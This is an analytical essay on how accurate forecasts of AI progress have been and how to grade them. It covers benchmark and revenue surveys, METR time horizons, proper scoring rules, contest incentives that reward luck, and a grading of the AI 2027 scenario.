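The benchmarks were too new to have long trends, and scores on some had changed too abruptly for a straight line to give a plausible forecast. FrontierMath scores had risen by over 20 points within about a month of the benchmark's release, a pace that would have taken them to 100% by spring.

For SWE-bench Verified, some people used the rule of thumb that once a benchmark's scores start climbing steeply, they soon reach the ceiling. This benchmark's ceiling is around 90% because some of its problems are flawed. The rule would have missed by about 9 points, roughly as much as a forecast of no change and slightly more than the median forecast. Epoch AI doesn't know why models were still below the ceiling at the end of 2025. Between them, the models it has tested have solved 87% of the problems.

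For RE-Bench and Cybench, the best evidence is the respondents' written reasons. On RE-Bench, people who relied on past rates of improvement mostly forecast between 0.9 and 1.2, and the result was 1.13. Those who forecast less than 0.9 gave little reasoning, and one called their own answer a naive guess. On Cybench, the median forecast was 20 points too low. Epoch AI thinks this was partly because people reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend, and partly because they expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking ability.

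This suggests that much of the survey's success came from people extending trends, and that some of its failures came from people who didn't. The evidence is indirect because only a few dozen people explained their forecasts, and those who extended trends used different data and got different answers.

Revenue is the only question in the survey with enough history for a simple growth rule. The survey listed the three companies' combined revenue as $4.7 billion a year, and the median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple each year. Tripling $4.7 billion gives $14.1 billion, slightly worse than the median forecast. But the $4.7 billion was out of date because it included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and tripling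 that gives $19.2 billion, which is closer than the median.

| Forecast of revenue at the end of 2025 | Amount | Gap from the result, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| "No change" from the correct figure | $6.4 billion | 2.2 |
| Tripling the survey's figure | $14.1 billion | 1.1 |
| Median forecast | $16 billion | 0.9 |
| Tripling the correct figure | $19.2 billion | 0.7 |

Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, so the growth rule failed too. The median forecast beat or lost to the same rule depending on whether the rule started from August or December data.

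On public opinion, by contrast, "no change" was a better forecast than the judgement of people who followed the subject closely, as it was for hydrogen and carbon capture. About 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem in late 2024. The median forecaster expected 2% a year later, and the result was about 0.6%. Some of those who gave much higher figures expected job losses or safety worries to make AI a leading issue. However, the forecasters probably put little effort into choosing between 1% and 2%, and the skill score of −461% is so low mostly because "no change" missed by so little.

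### Ranges in the 2025 survey

About a third of the respondents also gave 80% ranges, which should contain the result about 80% of the time.

| Question | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87.0% |
| RE-Bench | 86.6% |
| OSWorld | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 76.5% |
| Public concern | 73.0% |
| Cybench | 70.0% |
| Revenue | 57.7% |

Coverage averaged 81% on the five benchmarks, almost exactly what it should be, but the respondents were clearly overconfident on revenue. The 906 ranges are for only seven results, so the figures could look very different in another year. Good coverage also doesn't show that the ranges were narrow enough to be useful, since a group that gave very wide ranges on all five benchmarks would also have looked careful.

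Epoch AI also compared people who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The later group did slightly better on the benchmarks, averaging 0.059 against −0.014, but the gap could easily be chance (p = 0.39). The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found almost no correlation in the 2022 tournament between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-term risks.

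That is what we would expect if people with very different long-run views agree about next year's benchmarks. Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil both expect benchmark scores to rise quickly. They disagree about how much we can infer from those scores about replacing human workers, which Erdil expects to take decades. So a good record on benchmarks can't show which of them is right.

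### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry and superforecasters about once a month since June 2025 through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Within months, the panel's members made a mistake similar to those of 2022, even though they had the chance to learn from them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* includes forecasts, made in late 2025, of the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

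However, the benchmark is small, with scores based on 15 problems, and a reader's comment under the institute's post puts the jump in proportion. Each of the four best models had solved one problem when the survey was open, and GPT-5.2 solved five. The older models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that some AI could solve. The fivefold improvement would change greatly if a few more or fewer problems had been solved.

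A "no change" forecast would have been about 7%. If the record stayed at 33%, the panel's skill against that forecast would be about 27%, and any higher score during 2026 would reduce it. The panel correctly predicted a rise but greatly underestimated its size.

How the time-horizon forecasts of spring 2026 compare with a simple trend depends heavily on which trend is used. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, close to the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. Starting from April's record of 1.5 hours, a four-month doubling time gives 6.4 hours, which made the experts' forecast look like a sharp slowdown. But METR's long-run trend, a seven-month doubling time, gives about 3.4 hours, almost exactly the experts' median.

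A forecaster could also have extended the 80% horizon series. *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread (tdo, 2025), puts GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025. By 20 April 2026, the record was 3.6 times as long. Almost exactly as much time remained until the end of 2026, so repeating that growth gives 5.4 hours.

But METR had changed its tasks in between, and the new suite raised GPT-5's 50% horizon by 55%. If its 80% horizon rose by the same percentage, GPT-5 started from about 39 minutes, growth since then was only 2.3-fold, and the trend rule gives 3.5 hours. The panel's forecast is exactly on trend with this adjustment, which few people would think to make, and well below trend without it.

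The Mythos result of just over three hours in May had already passed the public's median forecast for the whole year. It was also within 20 minutes of the experts' median, with almost eight months left. For the experts to be right, the record would have to grow by only about 10% in that time.

Later measurements suggest a result above the panel's medians. If the week-long tasks reported from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues mean a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the 80% horizon is still about a seventh as long, the 80% horizon would be between five and six hours, closer to the four-month trend's 6.4 hours than to the panel's 3.4. This estimate is rough because the ratio between the two horizons varies by model.

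Forecasting METR's record partly means forecasting what METR will measure. METR says that its published horizons aren't a complete record of the most capable models, and that a result can appear well after a model's release. After the May update, it still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3. A panellist could be right about AI progress and still be marked wrong because nobody tested the model in time, although in this case the published results were enough to make the median forecast look low.

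The panel's longer-range forecast is much further from every trend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when a model would reach an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people eight hours or more. The median year was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. Starting from 1.5 hours, the task length would reach eight hours in February 2027 if it doubled every four months, and in September 2027 if it doubled every seven.

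The experts' median forecasts for the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and eight hours at the end of 2030, which implies one doubling every 39 months between those dates. The medians come from separate questions, so no single expert necessarily holds both views. But the panel as a whole expected growth to continue at its long-run rate until the end of 2026 and then slow to less than a fifth of that rate. The 2030 forecast is the bolder of the two, and most of the evidence on it should arrive during 2027.

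### Correcting for past errors

Survey medians have been too low for most of the AI measures on which companies compete, including MATH (twice), MMLU, Cybench, OSWorld, LiveCodeBench Pro and revenue. SWE-bench Verified is the main exception. But most of the individual public predictions graded in *2025 in AI predictions* overestimated AI, though that sample probably favoured optimists.

Raising the survey median would have improved most of these forecasts, but it would have worsened those for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. The FrontierMath forecasts also show how easily people overcorrect. Epoch AI's account is by a forecaster who argued in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and who thought 75% a reasonable forecast. He expected models to soon solve most of the graduate-level problems, which make up half the benchmark. He now thinks he read too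 much into o3's sudden jump and trusted the difficulty levels too much.

Cotra's forecasts are a good test of whether skill in one year carries over to the next. She came third in the 2025 survey, but within two months she called her forecast of 2026 time horizons much too conservative. She had good reason to think she could judge how far to depart from METR's long-run trend, but by her own account she didn't depart far enough.

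The panel's members have also raised their forecasts. Among those who answered in both the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. One upward revision could reflect surprising news, but a long run of them would be a sign of bias, because forecasters who can predict that next year's evidence will raise their forecasts should raise them now.

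### A trend in forecasting itself

The trend was recently right about AI's own forecasting ability when a skilled forecaster was wrong. ForecastBench publishes a line projecting when AI systems should match the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that people who extend such lines had long expected this to happen in 2026 or 2027.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026) reports the announcement in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and says he had not thought AI was close when he wrote about it a year earlier. He had argued that language models weren't good at producing insights near the frontier of human knowledge, but he changed his mind partly because they had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics.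 By 20 August, an AI system led the summer tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, and AI systems held five of the top ten places.

Parity here means the institute could not statistically distinguish the AI systems from the human forecasters, which is a weaker result than beating them. Alexander's other evidence includes a startup founder's account of turning $35 into $2 million on a prediction market, and such stories attract attention because people who lose money don't tell theirs. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasting. Beating a forecast that copies the prediction-market price is a stricter test, and none of the ForecastBench entries Dominus tested had demonstrably done so by August.

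## Whether boldness can be rewarded without rewarding luck

Survey medians have been too low for most measures of AI progress, and only a few people predicted the jumps. Some of those people predict jumps all the time, so giving them extra credit for the correct predictions could reward luck.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Suppose that each year a benchmark score has a 20% chance of jumping. One forecaster knows this and always says 20%, while another always says 90%. The table shows their average Brier scores, where lower is better.

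| Forecaster | Years with a leap | Years without a leap | All years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Always says 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If people check forecasts only after a leap in AI capability, a forecaster who always gives a 90% chance of one will look highly skilled. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains that if people judge forecasts only after extreme events, always predicting an extreme event becomes a good strategy.

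In a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each outcome was the sum of a predictable part and a larger random part. One forecaster knew the predictable part and forecast it. Another always added 2.5 to that forecast, a large error given that the outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. Over all the outcomes, the mean squared error was 0.67 for the good forecaster and 6.96 for the exaggerator. On the highest 5% of outcomes, the exaggerator had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. When the predictable part was large enough relative to luck, the good forecaster had the lower error on the extreme outcomes too.

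The same reversal appears in real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four statistical models of US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to 2011. The most accurate model overall scored worse than the simplest one when the comparison covered only the roughly 10% of quarters with very low growth or very high inflation. On those quarters, all four models also seemed better at forecasting inflation a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

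Giving surprises extra weight, without ignoring the other questions, causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a tournament counts the Brier score three times when a leap happens and once when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes in a 20% chance and states *p* expects a penalty of

3 × 0.2 × (1 − *p*)² + 0.8 × *p*²

This is lowest at *p* = 0.6/1.4, or 43%, so forecasters get a better expected score by reporting more than double the probability they believe. Any weight that depends on the outcome gives them a reason to misreport, so the score is no longer proper.

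Grouping the questions by forecast instead of by outcome avoids the problem. For example, a grader who checks all the questions where a forecaster gave a leap a 90% chance might find that one happened only 20% of the time.

### People who call rare events

*"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes a study of interest rate and inflation forecasts that the Wall Street Journal collected from professional analysts. The analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six of them, had the worst record overall, with an average error of 41.5% compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another analyst was among the few to foresee a bout of high inflation, and credited his forecast to a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous rounds.

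NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that because extreme outcomes are rare, people who weigh all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single sign predict them often. Suppose 20 of 100 questions end in a leap. A careful forecaster predicts 10 leaps and gets 7 right, while a reckless one predicts 50 and gets 14 right. The reckless forecaster has twice as many hits but makes 42 mistakes (36 false alarms and 6 missed leaps), compared with the careful forecaster's 16.

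Luck can make some forecasters look skilled even when nobody is reckless. If each of the 421 people who answered the AI Digest survey made one separate bold call with a 5% chance of success, about 21 would succeed without any insight. If only those 21 mentioned their forecasts afterwards, the public would see 21 people who seemed to have exceptional foresight.

Denrell argues that even two successful bold predictions are more likely to be a fluke than a sign of skill. Whether that's true depends on how common skill is. Suppose one bold forecaster in a hundred has insight and is right half the time, while the rest are right 5% of the time. After one hit, the chance that a forecaster is insightful is 9%. It rises to 50% after two hits in a row and 91% after three. A single hit therefore justifies paying attention to someone's next forecast, but not trusting it.

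### Contests that pay for extreme forecasts

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only when forecasters care about the score itself, but most contests reward the top few places. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters competing for one prize on one question. One believes the event has an 80% chance and the other 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she says 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, raising her estimated chance of winning to 80%. Her expected Brier score gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.18, but the prize depends only on who scores better.

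Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results, who modelled his rivals' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that prizes for the top places in Metaculus tournaments gave forecasters an incentive to distort their probabilities and withhold information.

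*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) proves that a longer contest doesn't always make forecasters report what they believe. A forecaster who is far ahead is more likely to win if she understates her confidence. Suppose that on each of 12 yes/no questions one contestant knows which answer is 90% likely, and her only rival always says 50%. If she says 90%, she beats the rival's Brier score only if more than 70% of her answers are right, which has a 97.4% chance. If she says 70%, she needs more than 60% right, and her chance of winning rises to 99.6%, even though her expected score worsens from 0.09 to 0.13. However, the paper also finds that two contestants stay roughly honest if each thinks they might win and neither knows much about the other's forecasts.

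MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, admits to a similar move in a football forecasting contest run by his mathematics department at York. In 2010 he was leading with a few matches left, so he protected his lead by replacing his own probabilities with more cautious ones. He won by 0.002 on the Brier score. His rule of thumb is that a winner needs a margin of 0.02 to be almost certainly the best forecaster, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

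Even when everyone forecasts honestly, the winner of a large contest may not be one of the best forecasters. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 100 questions and 300 entrants. The entrants' typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points, and each forecast was too high or too low at random. In two-person contests, the more accurate forecaster usually won, and someone with a typical error of 10 points beat someone with 15 points 78% of the time. But the most likely winner of the whole contest ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

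The best entrants make nearly the same forecasts, so they get nearly the same score and are in effect a single contestant. The weaker entrants' forecasts vary more, and a few happen to land closer to the actual outcomes. If each of the 100 events has a 50% chance, a perfect forecaster says 50% every time and scores exactly 25 in total. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random scores 26 on average, but has about a 15% chance of scoring below 25. With hundreds of such people, some will score well below it.

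Aldous qualifies this result. When even the best entrants were off by 15 points, better forecasters were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. His model also assumes that people's errors are independent, but real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. He quotes a study in which the top performers of one geopolitical tournament stayed accurate over the next two years and hundreds of questions, which luck alone wouldn't produce.

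Organisers can keep a single prize and still reward honesty by drawing the winner in a lottery. In Witkowski and colleagues' version for one question, each of *n* entrants has a chance of

1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 minus the squared error. The forecaster who believes 80% now has a 50.5% chance of the prize if she says so and 49.4% if she says 95%. Honesty pays, but the prize goes to the better forecaster only slightly more often than a coin toss would award it. Holding one lottery per question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries picks out the best forecaster in the long run, but only if the questions are independent.

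### Ten hits with one cause

Because questions about AI are seldom independent, ten correct forecasts can be much weaker evidence of skill than they look. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to each of ten leaps, the baseline gives 20%, and all ten happen. If the leaps were independent, the likelihood ratio favoring the forecaster over the baseline would be 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten depended entirely on whether one company released one model, the ratio would be 3 to 1.

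Most cases lie in between. If the scores on any two questions have a correlation of *ρ*, the average over *n* questions is only as reliable as the average over

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent questions.

| Correlation between questions | 10 questions count as | 100 questions count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The right correlation for AI benchmarks is uncertain, but at 0.5, ten correct forecasts provide as much evidence as fewer than two independent ones, and adding another ninety benchmarks barely helps. Witkowski and colleagues prove that in the extreme case, where the events are copies of one another, no contest rule can reliably find the best forecaster, however many questions it uses.

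When the answers to many questions depend on the same event, forecasters can also gamble on its outcome. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AI systems forecasting US politics for 2025 from a date before the 2024 election. A system that assumes one candidate will win, and answers every question accordingly, is much more likely to rank first than one that allows for both results.

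The same bet works on AI progress. Suppose the coming year is equally likely to be fast or slow, and each of many leaps has a 90% chance in a fast year and a 10% chance in a slow one. An honest forecaster gives every leap 50% and scores 0.25. A gambler who assumes a fast year gives every leap 90%, and scores 0.09 if the year is fast and 0.73 if it is slow. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler beats the honest forecaster about half the time. If others gamble on a slow year, a gambler will nearly always rank first. Paleka and colleagues don't know whether current AI forecasters do this, but they expect the leader of any such ranking to look better than it is.

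One way to avoid rewarding luck is to test forecasters over several separate periods. Each test needs a new forecasting date as well as new questions, so that any one hidden cause affects only one test. A record of AI forecasts covering 2024, 2025 and 2026 therefore contains about three tests of whether someone understands the overall pace of progress, even if it includes hundreds of benchmarks. Organisers can learn more from each year by also asking comparative questions, such as which of two benchmarks will rise further, because fast overall progress doesn't by itself determine the answers.

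### Scores that pay for justified boldness

A proper score can reward boldness without any bonus if the grader counts every question and fixes the baseline in advance. Suppose the baseline gives an event a 5% chance and a bold forecaster says 50%. On the log score, the forecaster gains 3.3 bits relative to the baseline if the event happens and loses 0.9 if it doesn't. If 421 people each make one such call and 21 get lucky, those 21 gain about 70 bits in total and the other 400 lose about 370. A forecaster who keeps making these calls breaks even only if the events happen about 22% of the time, more than four times as often as the baseline implies.

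This removes the reward for luck on average, but not in individual cases. Each of the 21 still has an excellent score after one question. MacKay calculates that even over 100 questions, someone whose probabilities are always 10 points off has a 16% chance of beating a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. He also warns that any payment must be proportional to the score. A bonus for passing some threshold brings back the incentive to gamble.

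MacKay proposes another proper score that gives more points for being right against the crowd's leaning than for being right with it. Copying the crowd's probability always scores 1. If the crowd says 20% and a forecaster says 60%, the forecaster scores 2.12 if the event happens and 0.35 if it doesn't. Someone who says 5% scores 1.11 if it doesn't happen and 0.23 if it does. Saying 60% scores 1.41 on average if the true chance is 60%, but only 0.71 if the crowd's 20% is right, so a person with no special knowledge does better by copying. The organiser has to fix the crowd's figure before scoring anyone, or entrants could try to move it.

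Some graders care mainly about large jumps, and a threshold-weighted score lets them concentrate on these without becoming improper. The forecaster gives a probability that the result will exceed each of several thresholds, and the grader decides beforehand how much each threshold counts:

score = Σ weight of threshold × (stated probability of exceeding it − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the result exceeded the threshold and 0 if not. The weights depend on the thresholds, not on the result, so the grader scores the forecast whether or not a jump happens.

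Suppose a grader counts only the thresholds of 80 and 160 hours for METR's 50% time horizon, weights them equally, and treats lower scores as better. A bold forecaster gives a 60% chance of passing the first and 40% of passing the second, while a cautious one gives 10% and 2%. If the horizon reaches 100 hours, the bold forecaster scores 0.32 and the cautious one 0.81. If it reaches only 40 hours, the bold forecaster scores 0.52 and the cautious one 0.01. In Lerch and colleagues' simulation, the good forecaster ranked first again under a similar score that counted only very high thresholds, with 0.018 against the exaggerator's 0.575.

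The method fails if the thresholds are so high that no result reaches them, because the best score then goes to whoever gave them the least probability, even if that person badly underestimated the risk. Lerch and colleagues found this in simulations where the true distribution had more extreme values than either forecast allowed for. The higher the threshold, the more often the worse forecast scored better. Similarly, if only the arrival of superintelligence were scored, whoever thought it least likely would have the best score until it arrived. Lerch and colleagues also found that weighted scores were often no better than the ordinary log score at telling good forecasts from bad, so using the log score on all the questions is usually simpler.

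Registering forecasts in advance helps counter the selection of winners after the fact. If all 421 people do it, anyone can see that 400 of them failed. In contests, MacKay adds, everyone should submit all their forecasts before the first event, so that those who fall behind can't start gambling. But registration doesn't stop the press from interviewing only the winners, and one person can register opposite forecasts under several names.

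The most direct test is to ask the winners for another forecast. Of the 21 lucky people, about one would succeed again on a second forecast with a 5% chance of coming true, and a third success would be very unlikely. The second test should cover a new period and include routine questions as well as dramatic ones, so that it doesn't reward the same gamble twice. The main drawback is delay, because bold forecasts about AI often concern events several years away, and people want to know whom to believe before then.

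### The case for outliers

Some people argue that public debate needs bold outliers even if their scores suffer. Forecasters who all try to be accurate tend to make similar forecasts, and on AI they have often been wrong together. An outlier makes others consider a possibility they had dismissed. Witkowski and colleagues cite a mathematical version of the argument, a 2013 model in which a simple average of exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than a simple average of honest ones. Honest forecasters all rely on the same public information, so the average gives it too much weight, and exaggeration restores some weight to what each person knows privately.

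Witkowski and colleagues reply that whoever combines the forecasts can make this correction. Methods that push the average of honest forecasts away from 50% consistently beat simple averaging in practice. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues credit their team's win in a large geopolitical tournament to tuning such methods, training, teamwork and grouping the best forecasters together. But nobody can make the correction properly if forecasters exaggerate by unknown amounts.

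The argument about debate is stronger, because no averaging method can produce an idea that nobody has voiced. But organisers can reward ideas separately from accuracy, as they did in the 2022 tournament by paying for reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Relying on the media to find useful outliers is risky, since experts who got more media attention were less accurate in Tetlock's earlier study.

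A forecaster who disagrees with the crowd doesn't have to exaggerate to be noticed. Suppose the crowd gives some leap in AI a 2% chance and one forecaster believes the chance is 20%. A forecast of 20% is already ten times the crowd's figure. On a logarithmic score measured against the crowd's, it gains 3.3 bits if the leap happens and loses only 0.3 if it doesn't, an average gain of 0.4 bits if the forecaster is right about the chance. Forecasting 90% to attract attention would lose 1.5 bits on average, and a ministry deciding how much to spend on preparations couldn't tell that the forecaster believed 20%.

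## How to grade a bold scenario that comes true late or in part

A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* is almost sure to be wrong somewhere, so graders must decide how much credit to give it when some of its events happen late and others never happen.

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, wrote a blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like". According to the forum post *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, he meant to continue the story past the point where machines matched people, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. A second forecast tests an author's skill better than a single success does, and Kokotajlo published his with four co-authors on 3 April 2025.

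*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over more and more of its research. In 2027 the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, and the story then splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for predictive accuracy, and they gave numbers and dates where they could.

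They also added a note in November 2025 clarifying that 2027 had been their most likely year for human-level AI, but that their median dates were somewhat later. Suppose someone gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, a 10% chance of happening earlier, and spreads the other 65% over many later years. 2027 is the most likely single year, yet the event will probably come after it. If it comes in 2029, the story's date was wrong, but the forecaster's probabilities may have been good.

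### The authors' own grade

In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, using a "pace of progress" multiplier. The multiplier is the time the scenario took to get to the point that reality has reached, divided by the time reality took. It is 1 if events keep up with the scenario, 0.5 if they move half as fast and 2 if they move twice as fast.

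OpenAI's valuation is a simple case. It was $300 billion when the scenario came out. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that valuation by October, after about six months, so the multiplier is two divided by six, or about 0.33.

The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to only 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth. OpenAI's revenue exceeded the prediction, reaching about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion.

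The headline result was that progress on the quantitative measures had run at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure depends on how the graders averaged. Averaging all fifteen predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them concerned computing power, which grew mostly as the scenario said. If those seven had all been exactly on pace, the other eight would have had to average only 53% to produce that mean. The team was grading its own forecast and had a reason to prefer the higher figures, but it thought they gave computing power too much weight. It therefore averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gives between 58% and 66%.

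The time horizon forecast got two grades from the same data. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory in the forecasters' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they shared then. The graph contained an error. A strict grader should still use 0.66, because readers saw the graph, although 1.04 is a better measure of the model's quality.

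The graders judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on pace, but some of these carried little risk. One was that companies would train their models to follow a written specification of good behaviour. The graders noted that this was already true at publication and that "as predictions go, this was an easy one". The prediction that the world would get its first glimpse of AI agents was not much riskier, since the same passage mentions Operator, an agent that OpenAI had already released. Harder predictions did less well. The scenario put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the graders estimated the real lead among the top US companies at zero to two months.

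### What a simple rule would have scored

A grade of 65% compares reality with the scenario, but it doesn't show whether the scenario did better than a naive baseline. To test that, a grader needs to compare the scenario's predictions on the same items with those of a rule that anyone could have written down in April 2025.

A rough calculation is possible for three of the items. It applies two trend rules that respondents to AI Digest's survey used: a rising benchmark score soon reaches its ceiling, here about 90%, and revenue triples each year. OpenAI had most of the $6.4 billion that the three companies in that survey were earning at the end of 2024, and the table assumes its share was $5.5 billion.

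| Prediction | Scenario | "No change" | Trend rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 72% | 90% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | $5.5 billion | $16.5 billion | $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation, June 2025 | $500 billion | $300 billion | No obvious line | $500 billion only by October |

The "no change" forecast missed the SWE-bench score by 2.5 points, while the scenario missed by 10.5. "No change" was also closer on the valuation, unless OpenAI was already worth more than $400 billion in June, but it did very badly on revenue. The trend rule did worse than the scenario on both items it covers, by 5 points on SWE-bench and by $1.5 billion on revenue.

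The fourth item is the time horizon. In March 2025, METR estimated that it doubled every seven months, or 213 days. On METR's old set of tasks, the 50% horizon of models released since 2024 has doubled every 109 days, about twice as fast as that estimate. The scenario's flawed graph was too fast by a factor of 1.5, and the corrected trajectory was almost exactly right. But METR's data for 2024 and 2025 alone already suggested a doubling time of about four months. A forecaster who extended that shorter trend would have been about 12% too slow, much more accurate than the graph and nearly as accurate as the corrected trajectory.

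Compared with simple rules, the scenario therefore did somewhat better than one would expect from the 65% figure. Events moved more slowly than in the scenario, but revenue and time horizons grew faster than the more conservative trend lines. The scenario's lead is small, rests on four items, and shrinks or disappears if the grader can pick the best rule for each item. Graders can't make the same comparison for AI's effect on the speed of research, which drives the plot, because in April 2025 there was no series of measurements to extend.

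### Why a false story is hard to call close

People who say that *AI 2027* was "close" are using an idea that philosophers have found surprisingly hard to define. In the 1960s Popper proposed that theory B is closer to the truth than theory A if three conditions hold:

- B implies every true statement that A implies.
- A implies every false statement that B implies.
- B implies some truth that A doesn't, or A implies some falsehood that B doesn't.

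In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, under this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than another. Suppose two stories about 2025 both said that SWE-bench Verified reached 85%, but story A said OpenAI's revenue stayed below $18 billion and story B said it passed $18 billion. In reality the benchmark fell short of 85% and revenue passed $18 billion, so A got both wrong and B got one right. But B implies that the benchmark reached 85% and revenue passed $18 billion, a false statement that A doesn't imply. B therefore breaks the second condition, and Popper's definition doesn't count it as closer.

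The same thing happens whenever someone improves a story but leaves an error in it.

1. Suppose the improvement adds a truth *t*. The story still contains some falsehood *f*, so it now implies "*f* and *t*", which is false and which the old story didn't imply.
2. Suppose instead that the improvement removes a falsehood *g* and leaves another falsehood *f* in place. The old story implied "if *f*, then *g*". Logicians count such a statement as true whenever its first part is false, so the new story has lost a truth.

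Either way, one of Popper's first two conditions fails. Only a scenario with no errors can count as closer to the truth, and no scenario with dozens of claims will be error-free.

The obvious repair is to count errors on a fixed list of claims instead of comparing everything the scenarios imply. Miller objected that the ranking can then depend on how the list describes the facts. Forecasts of AI milestones have this problem.

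| | First | Second | Third | Errors, counting dates | Errors, counting the first date and the two gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | | |
| Forecast X | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 3 | 1 |
| Forecast Y | 2027 | 2029 | 2030 | 1 | 2 |

X got every date wrong, but its only mistake was to start a year early. Y got two dates right but predicted that the first step would take twice as long as it did. The dates and the times between milestones contain the same information, but Y does better when graded on the dates and X does better when graded on the times between them. A company that needs to know when to act would prefer Y, while someone who wants to know how fast events will follow the first milestone would prefer X. Graders have to choose between these measures, but they can do so before the results are in.

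### What a speed multiplier assumes

The pace multiplier is one way to measure how close a scenario came to reality. Using it requires the strong assumption that events follow the scenario's course, only faster or slower.

First, a late scenario is a delayed version of the original only if its parts slow down together. In the February grading they didn't. Revenue ran slightly ahead of the predicted pace, while the valuation ran at about a third of it and SWE-bench at about a fifth. The 65% average hides this spread. *AI 2027* would simply be running late if every measure were at 65%, but soaring revenue with stalled benchmarks would be a different scenario.

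The grade also depends on whether the scenario's starting point was right. The scenario assumed that AI was already giving software research a certain boost in early 2025. METR then ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, and the scenario's team lowered its estimate of the boost. Its new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its old estimate for the beginning. In a comment under the grading, a member of the AI Futures Project said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh, because the boost had grown a good deal during the year. The forecast of growth may have been sound even though the starting estimate was too high.

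Some errors have no speed. OpenBrain's long lead over its rivals isn't late, and no multiplier can express that the real race was closer.

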